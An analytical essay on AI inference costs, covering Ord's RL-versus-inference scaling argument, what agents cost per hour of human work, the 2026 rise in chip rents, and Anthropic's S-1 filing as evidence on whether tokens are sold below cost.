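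| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Cost per attempt | $1 | $4 |
| Success rate on a hard task | 10% | 80% |
| Cost per success on the hard task | $10 | $5 |

The new model costs four times as much as the other on an easy task that both always complete, but it costs less on the hard task.

Distillation can turn some of the recurring cost back into a one-time cost, because the developer pays for the long reasoning once, in the lab. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the governance consequences depend crucially on whether developers use the extra inference mainly for distillation or mainly to serve customers.

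### What OpenAI's charts imply about reinforcement learning

Ord argues that RL can't deliver the same gains as longer reasoning. If it could, developers could pay for those gains once, in training, and users wouldn't have to pay for them with every answer. His argument rests mainly on two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition, one against the computing used for RL training and the other against the computing used to answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both scales were logarithmic and covered about a hundredfold range.

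Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from inference would take four tenfold increases in RL instead of two, or 10,000 times as much RL. (The rounded scores give a figure nearer 4,000, but Ord reads the slope as almost exactly half.) A tenfold increase in RL raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference.

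Ord checked this against later models. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, which is close to what he expected. The chart also shows that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed around three times as many tokens to match o3. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this comparison is weaker because Ord infers that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL from the pattern he is testing.

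RL was still a bargain at first because developers used so little of it. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute increases the whole training bill by about 9%. Once RL and pretraining are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by

(1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5

xAI had apparently reached that point with Grok 4, and in October 2025 Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

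He also estimated how much RL alone would be needed for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such jump had used about 100 times more pretraining, which earlier research equates with about 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, that means a million times more RL. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a similar ratio for converting pretraining into inference, with a tenfold saving in training compute requiring about 25 times more inference compute. MIRI adds that models with more training score higher at any inference budget, so the best results need both.

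Despite its poor returns, RL can be a cheaper way to improve a model with many users than extra inference. Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on RL and expects to spend $2 billion running the model over its lifetime (invented figures again). Ten times as much RL would cost an extra $1.8 billion, while getting the same gain by tripling inference would cost an extra $4 billion. But the next tenfold increase in RL would cost another $18 billion, while tripling inference would still cost $4 billion. On Ord's exchange rate, then, scaling RL saves money only up to a point.

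### What agents cost per hour of human work

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a human expert needs. This length is a measure of difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than the expert would. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of these horizons at about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measurements warned that many readers overstate their precision.

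In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the cost was growing even faster than the horizon. He divided the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the length of that horizon to get the cost per hour of human work. For this he used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the money available per task. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR keeps running a model until it has clearly stopped improving, and sometimes long after that.

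| | Cost per hour of human work on easier terms | Nearer the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest | $13 where it stops improving much |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

At those prices, o3 costs $525 per attempt at a 90-minute task and fails half the time, while the engineer charges $180. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall further behind the trend.

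Ord acknowledged that the chart covers only a few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from o1's, which may make both look several times too expensive. In December 2025 he called the evidence moderate, but by February, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he called it "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

A more serious problem is that dividing the spending limit on METR's chart by an agent's time horizon can greatly overstate what a task of that length costs. The same limit applies to every task. Raising it lets an agent finish some eight-hour tasks, which raises its estimated horizon, even if it still spends only a few dollars on a two-hour task. A 2026 reanalysis of METR's individual runs found that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. For current leading models, successful runs near the 50%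 horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share had not risen from one model to the next. These figures somewhat understate the agents' costs, since an agent is more likely to succeed on tasks that happen to be cheap. But even if every success came with a failure at the same price, the agent would cost only about 6% as much as the person.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains how the cost per task can rise sharply without agents becoming less competitive with people, who also charge more for longer jobs. If the length of the tasks agents can complete grows tenfold a year, and agents' cost for each hour of human work they replace stays the same, a task at the limit of the best model's ability costs ten times as much each year. Redwood Research suspects that most progress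 in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement, and the paper's graphs use invented data.

AISI's data give mixed evidence on whether longer tasks cost more per hour of human work. For 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against the time a skilled person would take. It describes the two as roughly proportional, which would keep the cost per human hour steady. But it also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. That is roughly a thousand times as many tokens for 60 times as much human work, so the cost per human hour would rise steeply.

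The cost of a record score has also risen on benchmarks whose questions stay the same, so bigger tasks can't explain everything. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores improved with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. Holding cost fixed removed about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond's science questions, but less than a fifth on the mock AIME and on SWE-bench Verified. Ord's account therefore fits science questions much better than software, where agents' costs currently matter most.

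### How long a new ability stays expensive

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI considered his figure of 10,000 shaky because it comes from a few points on a chart without numbers. It also expected RL methods to have improved since o3. In one study, a newer method raised scores more than twice as steeply as the widely used GRPO, though the study used far less computing than OpenAI does. If developers could double the slope that Ord measured, RL would do as well as inference and his figure would fall to 100. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings while RL was a tiny part of its training costs.

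Epoch AI also objects that new abilities get cheaper over time. Ord's analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out, so it leaves out how cheap their abilities later became.

Epoch AI concedes that for tasks within a model's reach, buying more inference often seems more efficient than buying more RL, and that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by letting the model work for longer. Users of a new ability therefore face a large cost per task at launch, and having more users doesn't lower it.

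Ord had written in December that users would have to wait for the newest abilities to become affordable. On the day of Epoch AI's reply, he wrote in the discussion thread that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending, which a benchmark that ignores cost wouldn't show. He expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027, and thought that adding more chips would eventually contribute perhaps half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020.

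What separates them is mostly how long the wait will be:

wait in years = log(cost at launch ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Ord's most expensive case is o3, at $350 an hour against $120 for a person. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, o3's work would match the person's price in six to eight months. An ability that starts at 100 times the affordable cost would take two to three years to become affordable. Practical use would fall further and further behind, as Ord expects, only if launch costs kept rising relative to what people charge. The reanalysis of METR's runs found no sign of that. But a customer who insists on the newest model will pay the launch price again with each release.

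### When paying more is still worthwhile

A buyer who could hire a person instead can work out the most that an agent is worth. The buyer pays for an attempt and for checking it, and if it fails, pays the person as well. Trying the agent first saves money on average when

cost of attempt + cost of checking < chance of success × the person's price

The same condition holds if the buyer keeps retrying, as long as the attempts are independent. A person charging $120 an hour would cost $240 for a two-hour task. If the agent succeeds half the time and checking costs $30, the buyer can pay up to $90 per attempt before the person becomes the cheaper option, so a rise from $1 to $4 hardly matters. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, it isn't worth using even for free, because each attempt saves $24 on average and costs $30 to check.

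Low success rates make some of the best models very expensive. On a benchmark of long office tasks that Artificial Analysis published in June 2026, the leading model cost about $31 per task and got the whole task right 3% of the time, according to Arize, a software company. That works out to roughly $1,000 for each fully correct result. If checking each attempt costs another $30, the agent is worth trying only when a person would charge over $2,000 for the same task. This calculation overstates the cost where a partly correct answer still saves someone work.

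Retrying is a poor way to stretch an agent to much longer tasks. *Agent Economics* sets out a simple model in which an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task 6% of the time. In this model, an agent that costs a tenth as much per hour as a person loses its cost advantage on tasks about 3.3 times its horizon (the task length it completes half the time), because it needs about ten attempts per success (2³·³ ≈ 10). Making the agent ten times cheaper extends that limit only to about 6.6 times its horizon. Ord, who proposed a model of this kind, now finds it convincing that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, which would make retries on long tasks somewhat more effective.

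Spending more on an agent can also stop producing further progress. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave agents around $10,000 a run to improve an already well-optimised version. Above a certain budget, which METR put at $3,000 at most, a person would have achieved more for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The better models gained 1 to 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, which adds that METR didn't test the newest models of that summer.

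Cheaper tokens would have changed little here, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Running the same agent twice would not have doubled the gain either, since METR expects an agent to run out of the kinds of improvement it can find. A sensible buyer would use the agent first and switch to people once an extra dollar spent on them would bring more improvement. That happens well before the agent's total contribution falls below what people would have achieved for the same money.

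The price a person would charge doesn't set such a limit when the buyer wants something other than a finished job. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve, to find out what the model could do. And nobody knows what a person would have charged to settle Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 when an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

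## The case that scarce chips and memory keep prices up

Renting an AI chip became more expensive in 2026, after getting cheaper for more than two years. The hourly price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, nearly quadrupled on one index between March and December. Some analysts conclude that users see little of the gain from better technology, because when demand for computing outruns supply, the owners of scarce memory, chips or data centres can charge more and keep the savings as profit. This explanation fits chip rents in 2026 well, but it fits token prices much less well, because they fell while rents were rising.

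### From memory chips to tokens

Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside its processor, and joining the two takes a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that packaging and HBM, rather than processors, had limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Fewer chips mean fewer servers, so data centre owners can rent to whoever pays most. Higher rent raises the cost of every token. Faster chips and better software lower that cost by producing more tokens per hour, but users see no saving if rent rises by the same factor.

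SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how this happened early in the year. Contract prices for ordinary server memory were heading for four to five times their level of a year before. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of parts. Some data centre operators then delayed or abandoned their orders because the returns no longer looked good enough, which kept more chips off the market. Meanwhile, demand jumped because of coding agents and image and video generation. By March it was nearly impossible to rent a recent Nvidia chip for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market, since it sells data on it and arranges some of the rentals, but other companies' price indexes also show a steep rise.

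Memory makes up a growing share of the cost of AI chip components. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of that cost at the start of 2024 to 63% (range 54 to 73%) at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of that $20 billion reflects more memory per chip rather than higher memory prices. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while its older H200 has 141.

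Epoch AI's quarterly figures for AI chip purchases add up to about $196 billion in 2025. Components made up roughly a quarter of that, and HBM, at 63% of component costs, made up about a sixth. If memory makers doubled the price of HBM and chip designers passed on exactly the extra cost, chips would cost about a sixth more. Servers make up 60% of the yearly cost of a data centre, so an hour of computing would cost at most a tenth more.

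The high price of HBM therefore can't explain a 40% rise in rents, let alone a doubling, but a shortage of HBM can. A designer with memory for a million chips can sell only a million, however many buyers want, so buyers' willingness to pay sets the price.

### Who has kept the gains from better chips

Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), but unevenly. Epoch AI, which divided the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over.

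The flat period fits the scarcity argument. Demand for Nvidia's H100 surged after ChatGPT appeared, and the price Epoch AI gives for the chip fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar would probably have been fairly flat even without a shortage, since most buyers were still buying the H100.

The later period fits less well. Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as the H100 did at its 2025 price. Nvidia could surely have charged more for it, given the queue, and yet buyers got a large part of the improvement. They might have got more from a seller with a smaller profit margin. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the GB300 on Epoch AI's figures, which price Google's chip at what Google pays its suppliers and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Some of that gap is Nvidia's margin,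 and some of it is a difference in design. (All these figures use the arithmetic speed on the specification sheet, so they don't capture improvements in memory, which matter more for writing answers.)

One can test whether the data centre owner passes the gain on by comparing rents with the cost of ownership. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the building cost spread over the life of the equipment and the cost of capital included, it arrives at $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that, at the price Epoch AI assumes of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its earlier estimate of the building cost was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

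By SemiAnalysis' conversion, 100 megawatts supports about 48,000 GB300 chips, so a gigawatt supports 480,000. The owner's cost is then

$8.5 billion ÷ (480,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.00 per chip-hour

If the servers last only three years, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and the hourly cost to $3.10. In early December 2026, the B200, a slightly slower chip of the same generation, rented for $6.62 or $8.92 an hour, depending on the index. Rents were therefore two to four times the cost of ownership. The gap is smaller for many owners, because a small cloud company borrows at higher rates than the large American one in Epoch AI's estimate, its chips stand idle between customers, and it may have bought its servers after prices rose. But these differences probably don't add up to more than $3 an hour.

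A year earlier, the gap between owners' costs and rental prices was very small. The previous version of Epoch AI's model, which covered H100 servers, put the cost at $10.8 million a year per megawatt, or about $1.60 per chip-hour at Nvidia's stated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. In October 2025 a typical one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 per chip-hour. Owners were then renting out chips at close to cost, but they stopped doing so in 2026.

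### Chip rents from 2023 to December 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the longest public price record, which covers the H100 from 2023. Its contract prices are the middle half of the prices that cloud companies and their customers report. Its composite price is an average that includes the rates clouds charge for renting by the hour. The table's B200 prices come from the index of Ornn, a computing trading platform that tracks completed rentals.

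| Date | H100, one-year contract | H100, SemiAnalysis composite | B200, Ornn index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 | – |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 | – |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 | – |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 | $2.31 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – | $4.95 |
| September 2026 | – | – | $6.75 |
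| December 2026 | – | – | $8.92 |

H100 rents fell from 2023 until the autumn of 2025, then rose. The midpoint price of a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October to $2.35 in March, an increase of almost 40%. Most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling, because Blackwell chips do the same work for less.

The composite price barely moved during those months. SemiAnalysis explains that clouds rarely change their posted hourly rates, so in a shortage the chips sell out before the price goes up. It listed hourly H100s as sold out from February, so the steady price didn't reflect how hard they were to rent.

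B200 rents rose sooner and further. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reported that they more than doubled in six weeks that spring, and linked the jumps to new model releases. This is plausible because a new model brings new users, but developers release models so often that almost any jump would fall close to a release.

*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the older H100 also became more expensive to rent. Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, as companies that couldn't get Blackwell chips turned to the four-year-old design.

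The indexes agree more on the direction of rental prices than on their level. In October, the average completed H100 rental on one index cost $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price in another sample was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In the three months to early December, the B200 price rose 40% on Ornn's index, from $6.38 to $8.92, and 20% on SemiAnalysis', from $5.52 to $6.62 (Сизов, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, 2026).

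Rental prices rose less for longer contracts. From May to November, the price of renting a B200 rose 28% on the spot market (for immediate use), 22% on a one-year contract and 14% on a two-year contract, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. This suggests that cloud owners expect rents to fall, because if they expected the shortage to last, they would have no reason to raise two-year prices by less.

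### What Anthropic paid for computing at short notice

Anthropic's November 2026 amended filing for its share sale, quoted in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), shows how the shortage raised costs for one large buyer. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing bill was for computing delivered under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year commitments. The extra cost reduced its margins.

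Anthropic didn't say how much more it paid than it would have on long-term contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same computing on long-term contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the whole bill would have been 17% lower. If the premium was 100%, the bill would have been 25% lower.

Its rental from SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its data centres, is the obvious place to look for an hourly price. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of the Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2. If the money paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be

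$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70 per H100-equivalent-hour

This figure is an upper limit, because the payment also covers an unknown part of Colossus 2. If that part was as large as Colossus 1, the price was $2.85. One-year H100 contracts cost about $2.40 at the time, so Anthropic may have paid a fifth more than the market rate or well over twice that rate. Epoch AI thought a large premium was possible.

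Later reports narrow the range. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that in late November SpaceX cut its rental price for small clusters of Blackwell chips to $10–12 an hour, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. A Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so these prices work out to $4.00 to $4.80 per H100-equivalent-hour.

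The size of the deal is consistent with this price. By November, two agreements with SpaceX came to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At $10–12 an hour, that would rent 350,000 to 425,000 Blackwell chips, or about 0.9 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the two sites together could supply more than enough. But nobody has published how many chips the agreements cover, and some of them are older models, so $4 to $5 remains an estimate.

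SpaceX may not have supplied all of the expensive computing. Cape Fear Advisors notes that an unnamed "Customer B" paid SpaceX $5.028 billion in the third quarter, almost exactly Anthropic's short-term total, and that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. Neither company's filing identifies Customer B as Anthropic. Dina reports that TechCrunch linked the weaker margins to deals with smaller clouds such as Britain's Nscale.

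Anthropic accepted these prices because it would otherwise have had to turn customers away. Earlier in the year it had capped use at peak hours, and Axios described paying customers "stuck on usage limits and outages." Subscribers who get fewer answers for the same monthly fee pay more for each one, even though the list price stays the same.

### Token prices fell anyway

Token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. If scarcity controlled what users pay, the two should have risen together. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, compares indexes of the two and attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap was widest in the autumn. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% and Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh's figures.

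For both to be true with an unchanged markup, each dollar of rent would have to produce about twice as many tokens as before, and each chip

1.48 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.9 times as many

in three months. That is more than better software usually achieves in so short a time. Most of the computing that the labs use also isn't rented at the spot price, since they signed long contracts for much of it before rents went up. And they may simply have accepted less profit on each token. Scarcity could still have kept prices higher than they would otherwise have been, but it was plainly weaker than the forces pushing them down.

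One of those forces appears in the growth of capacity. In the year that Epoch AI measured, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6 times, while their raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore support

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8 times

as much agent work as a year earlier. The rent for a unit of computing could rise by nearly 80% before the same agent work became more expensive. This is a problem for the claim that users see little of the gains, at least for users of agents. It also shows why counting chips by their arithmetic speed overstates the shortage, because newer chips improve most where agents need it, in memory.

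Capacity can grow and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, while capacity growing 4.6-fold a year rises by only 46% in a quarter. By the third quarter Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to 47%, almost the same rate as capacity. Its token prices were falling late in that quarter, so usage probably grew faster than revenue, but the gap between growth in demand and growth in capacity had still narrowed since the spring.

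### If the shortage ends

Much more computing capacity is coming. According to Parekh, JPMorgan forecast in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. It can give SpaceX 90 days' notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March.

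Some of the replacement capacity may arrive late. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda does not get the lease on a site. A new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a site ordered in response to the rents of spring 2026 will open in 2028.

Rents had already begun to slip in November 2026. SpaceX cut its prices by 20 to 35%, and Ornn's B300 price fell 24% from its October peak. Parekh reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX offered them to others at around $5 an hour when the market rate was $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", and brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent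 out servers they no longer needed.

This may be a temporary effect of a new American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which released capacity all at once. Сизов reports that Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch its data showed a one-time dip. Silicon Data's head of research had seen no effect on demand. The head of one small cloud company guessed that about a gigawatt would return to the market and thought that was too little to cause a glut. At 480,000 chips per gigawatt, that is about 3% of the chips JPMorgan expected to ship in 2026. B200 rents in early December were still well above their September level.

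If scarcity is the main reason that computing is expensive, short-term rents should fall first when the shortage ends, until they are little higher than rents on long contracts. Blackwell rents should then approach the $2 to $3 that a chip-hour costs the owner, a fall of half to three-quarters. Usage limits should loosen. Token prices should drop soonest for open-weight models, whose hosts have thin margins. OpenAI and Anthropic could instead keep the saving or spend it on training.

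The fall would also happen only once, after which the cost of computing would decline as chips improve, perhaps by a third a year. As the previous shortage ended, the composite H100 rent fell by 57% from late 2023 to October 2025, or about a third a year. The price of a fixed level of ability was falling five- to tenfold a year from 2024. Cheaper rents contributed to that fall, but most of it had other causes. A period in which rents halve within a few months would be a clear test. If the hosts of open models then cut their prices no faster than before, scarce chips had not been keeping those prices up.

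## The case that tokens are sold below their full cost

Critics of the AI companies argue that tokens are too cheap because investors pay part of the cost of every answer, and that prices will have to rise when the investors stop. This argument often mixes the claim that providers lose money on each token they serve with the claim that their revenue doesn't cover both serving customers and developing the next model. Anthropic's filings for its share sale show that it takes in far more than it spends on computing to serve customers. It is much less clear whether its revenue also covers development. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 fell far short of its costs.

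### A loss on each token and a loss overall

Suppose a provider takes in $100 million, spends $20 million on the computing that serves its customers, and spends $150 million on developing its next model (all invented figures). It loses $70 million, although it keeps 80 cents of every dollar after serving costs. If it doubles its sales at the same prices, revenue rises to $200 million, serving costs rise to $40 million, and it makes a $10 million profit. But a provider that spends $120 million to serve $100 million of sales loses more with every new customer, so it has to raise prices, ration use or find a cheaper way to run its models.

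Growth is therefore a rough test of whether a company loses money on its tokens. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Register report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Its operating loss (operating costs minus revenue) fell from $2.1 billion to $693 million. Costs per token and research spending also changed over that year, so the smaller loss doesn't prove that serving tokens is profitable. But a company that lost money on each token would normally lose far more after selling about 14 times as much.

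### What the critics argue

Zitron (2026) argues in *Exit Liquidity* that Anthropic timed its share sale to show investors the second quarter of 2026, its first with an operating profit, and that its finances will never look so good again. By his count, the company now has over $430 billion of obligations that it can't cancel. It faces costs that it didn't have in that quarter, so the profit is little evidence of whether today's prices can cover its future costs.

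Zitron also doubts that customers get their money's worth. He quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who finds no effect of AI on profit margins or revenue per worker at large American companies outside the technology giants. Slok thinks these companies are starting to treat tokens as a cost to cut. If he is right, providers can't count on raising prices later.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, adds that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, so a fall in token prices reduces that revenue. He also notes that Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest on its cash in those six months, more than its operating loss. That income will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash, and it has nothing to do with whether revenue from tokens covers their cost.

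PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest token prices on the market are below the cost of serving and that lenders fund the difference. This may be true of some sellers, but a low price is poor evidence of it because serving can be very cheap. DeepSeek's disclosure from early 2025 implied revenue of more than six times its chip costs, at prices that were then among the lowest for a leading model.

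Slok's test is too coarse to show much about AI's value to customers. The Fortune 500 companies that use Anthropic's models spend on average less than 0.1% of their total expenses on them, according to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许's account of a discussion of Anthropic's prospectus among SemiAnalysis staff. Even if every dollar spent on Claude saved five dollars, the net saving would average less than 0.4% of a company's expenses, which is easy to miss among everything else that moves profit margins.

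### What Anthropic's accounts show

Before the accounts were public, critics had reason to distrust Anthropic's claims of profit. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, wrote in September that the company was feeding the press stories of profitability based on accounting methods it wouldn't define. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, followed on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures.

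The table combines figures from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter costs are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter costs.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
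| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |

The compute figures include research and training as well as serving, as Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, notes. That makes them a strong test of the claim that Anthropic loses money on each token. Even if every dollar of computing in the third quarter had gone to serving customers, with none left for research, Anthropic would have kept

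1 − 9.86 ÷ 16.96 ≈ 42%

of its revenue. This minimum doesn't depend on how the company divides its computing between research and customers, which outsiders can't verify. It is an average over all customers, however, so some products could still lose money.

The claim was more plausible in early 2025, when Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By Epoch AI's figures, serving customers took about 40% of that spending over the full year. If the share was the same in the early months, serving cost about as much as Anthropic earned.

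Zitron's prediction that the second quarter would be the high point has held for one quarter. Each extra dollar of revenue came with 32 cents of extra computing costs from the first quarter to the second, and 80 cents from the second to the third. In the SemiAnalysis discussion on 27 October, before the third-quarter figures came out, one analyst praised Anthropic for turning 40% of each additional dollar of revenue into operating profit. That matches the change from the first quarter to the second, but in the third quarter revenue rose by $5.4 billion and the operating result fell by $1.5 billion.

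Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. The donation charges took no cash and are unrelated to the cost of tokens. Without the donation charges, the company would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. Anthropic's adjusted margin also leaves out share-based pay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19% to 15%, although adjusted profit in dollars rose slightly. Critics are right to want share-based pay counted, because employees would ask for cash if they didn't receive shares.

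The much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is a poor guide to the cost of tokens because $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of notes that Anthropic had issued to raise money. The notes turn into shares, so they become worth more to their holders when the company's valuation rises, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replies to the sceptics with the cash figures. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of it since its founding. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. Cash figures can look better than the accounts when a company delays paying its suppliers, as Anthropic's chip notes allow it to do. Still, investors can't have been covering a large loss on each token if Anthropic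 has most of their money left.

### The cost of serving alone

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers, by an estimate. If serving took exactly a third, Anthropic would have kept 82% of its revenue after paying for it. Kahn's figure for serving, $2.4 billion, is 27% of the total and gives

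serving margin ≈ 1 − 2.4 ÷ 16.3 ≈ 85%

SemiAnalysis also estimates 85%, and Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, presents that number as a problem for the critics. The estimates are probably not independent, since everyone started from the same filing. The remaining $6.5 billion or so went to research and development, less than the $9.7 billion Kahn reports.

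Electricity use is a partial check. SemiAnalysis says Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of computing rose in a year from about $16 million to over $60 million. If those are yearly figures, they can be compared with the roughly $8.5 million a year it costs to own and run a megawatt of AI data centre. That cost is about 14% of $60 million in revenue, which fits a serving margin of 85%. But Anthropic rents most of its chips, and rents in late 2026 were two to four times the owner's cost. At those rents, the margin would be between about 43% and 72%.

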